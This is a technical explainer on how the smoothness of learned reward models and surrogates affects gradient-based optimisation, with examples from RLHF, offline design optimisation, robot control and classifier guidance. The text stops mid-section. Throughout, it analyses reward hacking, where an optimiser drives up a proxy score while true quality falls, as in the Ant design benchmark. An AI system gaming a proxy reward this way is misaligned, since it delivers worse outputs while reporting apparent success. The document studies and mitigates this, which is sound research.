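# How the smoothness and differentiability of reward models affect gradient-based optimisation of AI outputs

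## Reward models, gradients and what it means for a score to be smooth

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output of an AI system, such as a paragraph, an image or a protein design, and returns a single number. This number is meant to predict how much people would prefer the output, or how well it would do in a measurement. Developers build reward models because human judgement and laboratory tests are slow, while a network can score millions of candidates. Most reward models are neural networks, which standard software can differentiate, so developers can compute the gradient of the score as well as the score itself. For an image, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change as each pixel became brighter. Following the gradient uphill usually takes far less computation than trial and error.

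Increasing a reward model's score may not improve the outputs, because the score is only a proxy for their quality. The proxy reward is the number that the optimiser increases, and the true reward is the quality that this number stands for. The two can have almost equal values everywhere and still have very different slopes. They can also agree closely wherever there are data but differ elsewhere. People describe both problems as a lack of "smoothness" in the reward, although a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

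### Fitting a score to comparisons

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so labellers were asked to pick the best of four texts instead. In most later work, labellers compare two texts.

The usual statistical model for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

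$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies the scores $r$. For text, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Given a prompt $x$, a completion $y_c$ that the judge chose and a completion $y_r$ that the judge rejected, the loss for that comparison is

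$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen text scores two points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the dataset is small.

Training a model to raise its score from a reward model can work well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them and trained a summariser to score higher on it. Human judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time.

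The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. This ambiguity is harmless for a gradient-based optimiser, because adding a constant to the score doesn't change its gradient.

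A more serious problem is that the loss depends only on the scores of particular outputs, not on how the score changes around them. Suppose a learned score is wrong by at most 0.01 everywhere. The difference between two scores is then wrong by at most 0.02, and because the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most 0.005. Hardly any test set is large enough to reveal an error that small, yet the slope of the score can still be wrong by any amount. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a network can predict preference probabilities accurately if the true reward is regular enough, but this does not guarantee that its gradient is accurate.

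### What the gradient changes

One way to use a reward model is to change the output directly. The optimiser holds the reward model $r$ fixed, starts from an image or design $y$ and repeats the step $y \leftarrow y + \eta \nabla_y r(y)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The derivative $\nabla_y r$, taken with respect to the output being scored, is called the input gradient.

The alternative is to change the generator's weights so that its later outputs score higher. If the generator turns random noise into an image through differentiable steps, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the weights by multiplying the input gradient by the derivative of the image with respect to the weights. A misleading input gradient therefore spoils both methods, although the generator's weights limit the directions in which its images can move. Text needs an indirect method because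 words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Four properties behind one word

A score is *continuous* if a small enough change in the output always gives as small a change in the score as one likes. It is *differentiable* at a point if it has a well-defined slope there. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|r(a)-r(b)| \le L\,\|a-b\| \quad \text{for all outputs } a \text{ and } b,$$

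so a small $L$ rules out abrupt changes in the score. It is *β-smooth* if

$$\|\nabla r(a)-\nabla r(b)\| \le \beta\,\|a-b\|,$$

which rules out abrupt changes in the slope. The properties come apart easily, even for functions of one variable:

| Score | Continuous | Differentiable | Lipschitz constant | Smallest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $x>1$, otherwise 0 | no | not at the jump | none | none |
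| Absolute value of $x$ | yes | not at 0 | 1 | none |
| $-x^2$ | yes | yes | none on the whole line | 2 |
| $0.01\sin(1000x)$ | yes | yes | 10 | 10,000 |
| $20e^{-(x-3)^2/2}$ | yes | yes | about 12.1 | 20 |
| $1/(1+e^{-(x-1)/0.001})$ | yes | yes | 250 | about 96,000 |

The last row is a logistic curve so steep that it looks like the first row's step on any ordinary plot, yet it passes every yes-or-no test for smoothness. The sizes of the constants tend to matter more for optimisation than whether they exist.

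Neural networks are usually continuous, because the standard layers (matrix multiplication, the usual activation functions, and the softmax that turns numbers into proportions) are continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions. The score is therefore a continuous function of pixel values, or of embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Its gradient can still be discontinuous. The common ReLU activation returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A network of linear and ReLU layers is piecewise linear, and its input gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Smooth activations remove these jumps, but the gradient can still be very large. If each of ten layers can stretch a distance threefold, this guarantees only that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $3^{10}$, about 59,000.

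Continuity fails when a step in the pipeline chooses between discrete values, as when pixels are rounded to whole brightness levels or a threshold turns a score into pass or fail. Rule-based rewards for mathematics are a common example. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as the sum of two checks, one for whether the final answer is correct and one for whether the reply follows the required format. Such a reward takes only a handful of values, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists and gives an optimiser no direction.

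### A ripple and a bump

Suppose an output is a single number $x$ with true quality $-x^2$, so the best output is 0. Two proxies for this quality fail in opposite ways.

The ripple proxy is $-x^2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope, $-2x + 10\cos(1000x)$, is wrong by up to 10. At $x=1$ the true slope is −2, while the proxy's slope near there ranges from about −12 to about +8. Everywhere between −5 and 5 the ripple is steep enough to cancel the true slope, so the proxy has a small peak roughly every 0.006. Gradient ascent from $x=3$ with tiny steps stops at the nearest peak, having gained almost nothing. The proxy's highest point is at $x \approx 0.0016$, an essentially perfect output, so someone who ignored the gradient, scored a fine grid of candidates and took the best would do very well.

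Gaussian smoothing removes almost all of this slope error. It replaces the score at $x$ with the average score at $x+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the width of the averaging. Averaging multiplies a sine wave $\sin(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.005$ and $\omega = 1000$, this factor is $e^{-12.5}$, about 0.000004, and the largest error in the slope falls from 10 to less than 0.00004. Averaging also lowers the parabola by 0.000025 but does not change its slope. Gradient ascent from $x=3$ now reaches $x=0$.

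The bump proxy is $-x^2 + 20e^{-(x-3)^2/2}$. Suppose the ascent starts at $x=0$, where true quality is highest. The slope there is about +0.67, all of it from the bump, and the optimiser climbs without obstruction to $x \approx 2.72$. The proxy rises from 0.2 to about 11.8, while true quality falls from 0 to about −7.4. Smoothing with σ = 0.005 lowers the top of the bump by only 0.00025, which is too little to meaningfully change this outcome.

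The largest slope errors of the two proxies are similar, 10 for the ripple and 12.1 for the bump. But the ripple's error reverses direction every 0.003 and so averages out, while the bump's error keeps the same direction along the whole route. The bump proxy is also much smoother by the formal measure. It is β-smooth with β = 22, compared with 10,002 for the ripple proxy. This smoothness makes it easy to climb, but climbing it leads to the wrong place.

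Much wider smoothing would help here. With σ = 3, the peak moves to $x \approx 0.57$, where true quality is −0.33. This works because true quality is a parabola, and averaging doesn't change a parabola's slope. If true quality had any detail narrower than 3, the same averaging would smooth it away along with the error.

Climbing the bump is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls or fails to rise as much. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the true reward minus the proxy the "proxy gap". They say hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the real objective. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and say it occurs mainly among outputs that were rare in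 the evaluator's training data. Likewise, in the toy example, if every comparison in the dataset had used outputs below $x=0$, the bump would have changed no score there by more than 0.22. Getting stuck on a ripple is a different failure, since neither reward moves much and a developer who watches the score will at least notice that it has stalled.

### The gradient of an average

A generator with weights $\theta$ produces each output $y$ at random with probability $p_\theta(y)$, so training it means raising the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over these outputs. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the two main ways to estimate the gradient of such an average from samples.

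The policy gradient differentiates the probabilities. Since $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)\,dy = \int r(y)\,p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\,dy = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

In practice the developer samples some outputs, scores them, multiplies each score by the direction in weight space that would make that output more likely, and averages the results. The reward enters only as a number, so the objective doesn't have to be continuous or differentiable, as *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) observes that the formula also applies to discrete outputs, but that its estimates can be very noisy. The standard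 way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to zero.

The pathwise gradient differentiates the reward instead. It needs a recipe $y = g(\epsilon,\theta)$ that produces the output from the weights and from noise ε whose distribution does not depend on them. The average is then over ε alone, and the derivative can move inside it:

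$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[r(g(\epsilon,\theta))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta g(\epsilon,\theta)\big].$$

For a normal distribution, each sample is computed as $y = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. Shifting the mean $\mu$ shifts every sample by the same amount, so the pathwise gradient with respect to $\mu$ is the average input gradient over the samples.

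Moving the derivative inside the average is valid for well-behaved continuous rewards but fails at jumps. For example, a reward might be 1 when $x$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, with $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the pathwise estimate is zero. But the expected reward is the probability that $x$ exceeds 1, which rises as μ increases. Its derivative with respect to μ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold, $e^{-1/2}/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.242$. The policy gradient gives the correct value. Here $\nabla_\mu \log p = x - \mu$, which equals $x$ at μ = 0, so each sample contributes $x$ if it exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. About 15.9% of samples exceed 1, their average value is about 1.53, and the product is 0.242. The estimate is noisy, though, and without a baseline it takes nearly 600 samples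 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analyse a step of this kind in simulated robots, where contact between objects produces jumps. They point out that because every pathwise sample is exactly zero, the estimate also has zero variance, so a developer who judges it by its spread will mistake it for a perfect one.

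Making the reward continuous does not remove the problem. If the steep logistic curve from the table replaces the step, the pathwise gradient is correct on average, but nearly all of that average comes from samples within about 0.01 of the threshold, and only one sample in 200 lands there. Nearly four in five batches of 50 contain no such sample, so the estimate is close to zero with hardly any spread. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It defeats the natural compromise of mixing the two estimators and giving more weight to the one with less variance, because the misleading estimate is the one that looks precise.

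It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in controlled examples and built a test that falls back on the policy gradient when it detects a likely jump. On standard robot-control tasks, however, weighting the two estimators by their variance at each time step worked well without that test, and empirical bias seemed to matter little. Those gradients came from physics simulators, and learned reward models may well behave differently.

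More generally, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that the variance of the pathwise gradient has an upper bound set by the square of the Lipschitz constant, regardless of the number of parameters. This bound is low for rewards that change gently, which is why people prefer pathwise gradients when they are available. For jagged rewards, however, pathwise gradients can have higher variance than policy gradients. For example, when the ripple proxy is sampled around $x=1$ with standard deviation 0.005, the correct gradient is −2. A single-sample pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.1, compared with about 3.2 for a single-sample policy-gradient estimate that uses the average score as a baseline.

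One identity underlies all of these cases. When a generator samples from a normal distribution around μ, its expected reward is the average of $r(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)$, which is the definition of the Gaussian-smoothed reward at μ. Sampling therefore smooths the objective even when nobody intends it to. Suh and colleagues stress that the expected reward is differentiable even if the underlying reward is not, and that noise filters out small local peaks and gives flat regions a slope. A reward with a jump can therefore still be a good training signal, provided the gradient estimator can handle the jump.

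Sampling only slightly reduces the bump's effect. When the generator samples with a standard deviation of 1, the centre that maximises the expected bump proxy moves from 2.72 to about 2.27. Average true quality at that centre is −6.1, compared with −1 for a generator centred on 0 with the same spread.

### The KL penalty

The common defence against errors of this broad kind is to restrict how far the generator may travel. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a generator $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the generator as it was before this training began, it is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over outputs from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

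$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Papers usually write the weight λ as β, which is unrelated to the β in β-smoothness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, for text, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the completion, while the penalty accumulates token by token from differences in log-probability.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in some of the early work on language models, partly to keep the generator within the range where the reward model was valid. Stiennon and colleagues give the same reason and add that the penalty encourages variety by deterring the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded text for positive sentiment, letting the model drift further from its starting point raised the reward but made the text less natural.

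Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance $d$ apart have a divergence of $d^2/2$. In the toy example, with the reference centred on 0, setting λ = 1 moves the best centre for the penalised bump proxy from 2.27 to 1.91. The best centre is 0.55 with λ = 5 and 0.24 with λ = 10. At 0.24, average true quality is −1.06, very nearly the best possible.

That result makes the penalty look better than it is, because the reference was already at the best output. Ackermann and colleagues object that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, slows training and may not improve the result. They cite recent work that drops it for tasks with rule-based rewards, but warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or from a language model acting as judge. The penalty also limits learning in our example if the reference is at $x=-3$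 instead. With λ still at 10, training stops near −2.5 with an average true quality of −7.2, which is worse than the −6.1 reached with the bump and no penalty.

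## Designs and robot actions optimised against a learned score

An engineer who wants a faster walking robot or a brighter fluorescent protein may have thousands of old designs with measured scores but no budget for new tests. Offline model-based optimisation tries to find a better design from such a fixed dataset alone. Engineers usually first fit a neural network that predicts a design's score. This network, called a surrogate, is a reward model trained on measurements instead of human comparisons. They then take a good design from the dataset and adjust it along the input gradient to raise its predicted score. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) still describes this as the most common approach.

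The search is only useful if it finds a design that differs from the old ones. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain why this can work in *Design-Bench*, a widely used set of test problems. If quality is a sum of contributions from separate parts, and the best version of each part appears somewhere in the data, a surrogate can learn to combine parts that never appeared together. But the search gets riskier as it moves further from the data. They drew 3,200 random designs for several tasks, and these scored lower overall than the designs in the dataset, so good designs seem to occupy a thin region of a mostly bad space.

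### Why the ascent leaves the thin region

The problem appears even with a linear surrogate. Suppose a design consists of 60 numbers, but the designs in the dataset (once centred) vary along only one direction, in which true quality rises by 1 per unit. Training sets the surrogate's slope in that direction to 1. The data don't constrain the other 59 slopes, which keep their random initial values, say 0.2 or −0.2 each. The predicted gain from a small gradient ascent step is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, which is 1 + 59 × 0.04 = 3.36. About 70% of the predicted improvement therefore comes from the 59 directions that the data don't constrain.

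These errors do not cancel out, because ascent moves each of the 59 numbers whichever way raises the prediction. If true quality falls in those directions, the design gets worse as its predicted score goes up. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025) calls this "objective hacking" and equates it with reward hacking.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, left the search as it was and changed how the surrogate learns. Their conservative objective models (COMs) minimise

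$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]\Big),$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the measured score.

The squared-error term is ordinary regression. The term with μ lowers the surrogate's score on designs that an optimiser would be likely to find. The training procedure produces these designs by starting from designs in the dataset and running 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The designs change as the surrogate does, so the procedure keeps looking for new overestimates to lower. On its own, this term would also lower the scores of designs in the dataset, so the last term raises them again. The idea resembles adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from inputs altered to fool it.

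The weight α is hard to choose by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. The algorithm therefore adjusts α to keep the difference between the two averages below a threshold τ, which is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. Because the scores are normalised to a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for continuous designs allows 50 steps of ascent to raise the predicted score by up to half a standard deviation on average.

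This threshold also limits the slope, because a small ascent step of size η raises the prediction by about η times the squared length of the input gradient. A cap on the total gain is therefore roughly a cap on the average squared gradient along the route. For a design of 60 numbers, the published step size is about 0.39, which gives a typical slope of at most 0.16 standard deviations per unit of distance. COMs thus flatten the surrogate along the routes the optimiser takes, although they are usually presented as an alternative to smoothing.

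The final search also runs for 50 steps, starting from the best designs in the dataset. A longer search could reach designs whose scores training had never lowered, and the surrogate could overestimate those as much as before.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large enough α, the surrogate's average score on the designs that ascent finds is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true function has a finite Lipschitz constant and that the surrogate's is sufficiently larger. It also treats the network as so wide that training changes its outputs almost linearly, and it adds noise to the ascent so that every design has some chance of appearing. The guarantee covers an average, so individual designs can still be overrated. It also doesn't ensure that the gradient points towards better designs, because subtracting a large enough constant from any surrogate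 would satisfy the bound without changing its gradient.

DNA and protein sequences are discrete, so the method represents each of their positions by log-probabilities over the possible letters. Gradient ascent changes these log-probabilities, and the method then converts the result back into a sequence.

### What the seven tasks showed

Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and its result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in a larger hidden dataset and 1 to the best. The table combines the results of Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues with those of Trabucco, Geng and colleagues.

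| Task | Design | Best in dataset | Plain ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP: protein fluorescence | 237 amino acids | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| TF Bind 8: binding to a protein | 8 DNA letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 |
| UTR: gene expression | 50 DNA letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Superconductor: critical temperature | 86 numbers | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant: body of a walking robot | 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
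| D'Kitty: body of a walking robot | 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper: controller of a hopping robot | 5,126 network weights | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

The Ant result is the clearest case of reward hacking here. Plain gradient ascent started from the 128 best designs in the dataset, the best of which scored 0.565. After 200 steps, its best design scored 0.293. A policy-gradient method, which never follows the learned score's slope, did slightly worse at 0.266, so the misleading slope was not the only cause. Both methods were maximising a learned score that was wrong away from the data.

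The other baselines included an evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation and several methods that train a generative model to stay near valid designs. COMs had the highest average over the seven tasks, 0.985, and gradient ascent on the mean prediction of five surrogates came second with 0.852. Most of that lead comes from Hopper. Without it, COMs average about 0.81 and model inversion networks, a generative method, about 0.80. There is also reason to be wary of Hopper, which *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out of its main tests and lists among tasks with noisy or inaccurate scoring functions. Nearly all the methods tied on GFP and UTR, so Trabucco, Geng and colleagues dropped both from the benchmark.

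Scoring only the best of 128 designs also makes a method look better than its typical design would. On Hopper, the median COMs design scored 0.375, far below the best controller already in the dataset. The median score would matter more to an engineer who could build only one design.

The ablations are stronger evidence for COMs than the averages are. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues tracked the true score after every ascent step. With an ordinary surrogate, the true score reached a good value and soon fell, so success depended on stopping at the right moment, which an engineer can't identify without new measurements. With COMs, the true score stayed high. On Hopper, COMs also came close to their best result with 55 test evaluations, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best. The effect of τ is harder to interpret, because the paper reports that larger values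 made the search more stable, even though a larger τ means a weaker constraint in its formula.

### How strong plain ascent proved to be

Earlier papers had described plain gradient ascent as a weak baseline. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues found it competitive with complex generative methods on four of the eight tasks in the 2022 benchmark, and it had the highest score of any method on Superconductor. They attributed much of this to normalisation, which rescales every input and score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without normalisation, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on Hopper. A surrogate can look steep or flat merely because of the units used to record the data. A variable measured in millimetres gets a gradient a thousand times smaller than the same variable in metres.

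How well the data cover the space probably matters too. The TF Bind 8 dataset contains the worse-scoring half of all possible sequences, so ascent can't go far from a known example. Ant has about 10,000 training designs in a continuous space of 60 dimensions. Plain ascent nearly solved TF Bind 8 but ruined good designs in Ant. The results of plain ascent also depended on the number of steps, and the benchmark's developers had no way to choose that number from the dataset alone.

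### Smoothing the surrogate directly

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) blamed the failure of plain gradient ascent on the "highly non-smooth nature" of neural networks. Its method, robust model adaptation, assumes that a good surrogate's output should change little when its input changes slightly, and enforces this before and during the search.

Before the search, the surrogate learns to predict the right score after Gaussian noise has blurred the design and after a worst-case change to its own weights, limited to a small fraction of each layer's size. This covers only the neighbourhood of the data, and the search soon moves elsewhere. So before every ascent step the method changes the weights again, choosing

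$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \|\nabla_x f(x_t;\theta')\| + \alpha\big(f(x_t;\theta')-f(x_t;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2$$

from weights close to the original ones. The first term flattens the surrogate at the current design $x_t$, and the second keeps its prediction there from changing much. The search then follows the gradient of the adjusted surrogate.

The method shrinks the gradient and then follows it with Adam. This optimiser divides each gradient component by a running estimate of its size, so shrinking all the components equally has little effect. The adjustment can help by changing the gradient's direction, if it removes more of the spurious slope than of the real one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it penalises both alike.

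On six tasks from an early version of Design-Bench, RoMA averaged 1.705 on a scale where 1 is the best design in the dataset. COMs averaged 1.589 and plain ascent 1.237. Another method, NEMO, reached 1.687, so RoMA's lead was only about 1%. Its lead over NEMO was larger for median designs, which averaged 1.103 against 0.960. In an ablation on Hopper, the weight perturbations and the adjustment during the search each improved the result.

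These results have been hard to reproduce. *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) reports in a footnote that neither RoMA's nor NEMO's results could be reproduced on the latest version of the benchmark. When Dao and colleagues re-ran RoMA, it scored 0.569 on Ant, better than plain ascent at 0.303 but far below COMs at 0.897. On TF Bind 8 it scored 0.665, below plain ascent at 0.980. The TF Bind 8 score had a standard deviation of zero over 16 runs, which suggests that every run had the same best score and that something in the setup may have been broken.

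The benchmark has changed enough to reverse some comparisons. For Ant, the earlier paper by Yu and colleagues reports unnormalised scores of 399.9 for plain ascent and 378.8 for COMs, which on its own would suggest that conservatism slightly hurts on this task. In the 2022 benchmark, plain ascent scores −100.3 and COMs 535.1.

There is also a theoretical objection from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, who argue that smoothing may be ineffective when the true function is not smooth. D'Kitty is one such case. In an example from Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, a small change in the angle of one front leg sharply reduces performance. A surrogate that must change slowly cannot represent that drop, so it will overrate designs just past it. However, the proof for COMs also requires a finite Lipschitz constant, so the two approaches differ less than the objection suggests.

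### Flatness in the weights

More recent work has penalised sensitivity to the surrogate's weights. Dao and colleagues define a surrogate's sharpness as the largest change in its average prediction when its weights ω move by at most ρ. For small ρ, a first-order expansion gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big|h(\omega+\delta)-h(\omega)\big| \approx \rho\,\|\nabla_\omega h(\omega)\|,$$

where $h$ is the average prediction over the dataset. Their method, IGNITE, fits the data while keeping this quantity below a limit. They reason that if some nearby setting of the weights would reproduce the true function, and predictions barely vary among nearby settings, then the surrogate must already be close to the truth.

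IGNITE penalises the gradient of the surrogate's average prediction with respect to its parameters, whereas the optimiser follows the gradient with respect to the input, and the two can be unrelated. For example, a linear surrogate $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ with centred inputs has an average prediction of $b$ whatever $w$ is, so the IGNITE penalty is the same for every $w$. But the input gradient is $w$, which can have any size or direction. In a deep network, the same weights affect both gradients, so the penalty may have some influence on the input gradient, but how much has to be tested empirically.

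The measured benefit is small. Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 methods on four tasks, and it improved the best score in 35 of the 44 cases, by about 1.9 percentage points on average. It made four cases slightly worse. Many of the gains are smaller than the spread between runs. On Ant, for example, plain ascent rose from 0.303 to 0.320, with standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.044, and still ended far below the designs it started from. On TF Bind 10, a longer version of the DNA task, IGNITE cut the surrogate's sharpness at the designs that ascent found from 1.07 to 0.63, but the best score barely changed, from 0.651 to 0.653.

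*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) describes a related method that penalises how often small changes to the model push its output past a chosen threshold. The paper reports consistent gains from adding this method to existing optimisers.

Other researchers have tried to correct the direction of the gradient. A dataset of scores contains no gradients, but the difference between two designs' scores equals the slope accumulated along the line from one to the other. Gradient matching trains the surrogate's gradient to agree with these differences. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) combines gradient matching with training on artificial functions, for cases such as drug design where measurements are few. Gradient matching targets the right quantity, but each pair of designs constrains the slope only along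 the line between them. In the example with 60 numbers, the slopes in the other 59 directions would remain arbitrary.

Some researchers now doubt that regression is the right way to train a surrogate. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites an argument that surrogates should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their scores, which would make them more like reward models trained on comparisons. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that learn from sequences of successively better designs, imitating an optimiser with access to real measurements.

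### Robot actions and learned value functions

Robot control uses the same kind of gradient, but the learned score keeps changing. In an actor-critic method, a network called the actor chooses an action $a = \mu_\theta(s)$ in each situation $s$, and another called the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking that action. As *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) explains, $Q$ cannot be computed analytically, which is why these methods learn an approximation to it. The deterministic policy gradient then improves the actor by differentiating through the critic:

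$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big].$$

This is a pathwise gradient with the critic in the place of the reward model.

Unlike a designer with a fixed dataset, a robot that is still learning can try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. However, the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for each step is the reward just received plus its estimate of later reward, calculated using the action the actor would choose next. Since the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, an accidental peak in the critic's ratings can enter the targets and inflate its estimates for earlier situations.

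In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced TD3, which counters this with a technique called target policy smoothing. It adds noise to the next action before the critic evaluates it:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s',\,\mu'(s')+\epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),-c,c\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and the primes on $Q$ and μ mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The standard settings are σ = 0.2 and $c$ = 0.5, for actions between −1 and 1. The critic therefore learns, on average, from the value of a small neighbourhood of actions rather than a single action.

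Like Gaussian smoothing of any score, this reduces narrow errors more than broad ones. For one action variable, and ignoring the clipping, averaging with σ = 0.2 reduces a bell-shaped error of width 0.05 to 24% of its height, but an error of width 1 only to 98%. For broad overestimates, TD3 relies instead on taking the minimum of two separately trained critics, which cancels an overestimate unless both critics share it.

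The ablation by Fujimoto and colleagues is consistent with these separate roles. Removing the smoothing from the full algorithm lowered the return by more than a quarter on a simulated hopping robot but by less than 1% on a four-legged one, where removing the second critic lowered it by about four fifths.

An actor can also get stuck on a poor action even with a perfect critic, as *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) points out. The paper studied a pendulum task in which some ranges of action are invalid or unsafe, so the value function has several separate peaks. A TD3 actor climbed the nearest peak and stayed there, although a better one existed elsewhere. The paper adds that gradient methods often escape poor optima when they train a network's weights, because there are so many weights, whereas a robot's actions may have only a few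 dimensions. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* suggests that the randomness in reinforcement learning could explain why it often avoids poor optima in practice. In the pendulum task, though, noise wide enough to connect the peaks would also average in the forbidden actions between them, lowering the value of good actions close to the forbidden ranges.

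## Steering image generation with the gradient of a classifier

Plain gradient ascent does nothing to keep a design close to valid ones, but an image generator can. In classifier guidance, a generator trained on real photographs produces an image in many small steps, and at each step the gradient of a classifier pushes the image towards a chosen class, such as "goldfinch". The classifier's log-probability for that class acts as the reward model, and the sampler computes its gradient with respect to the unfinished image.

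### How the classifier shifts each step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise) as $t$ increases, and a network learns to predict ε from $x_t$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network's prediction to draw a slightly less noisy version from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then repeats this, often 250 times.

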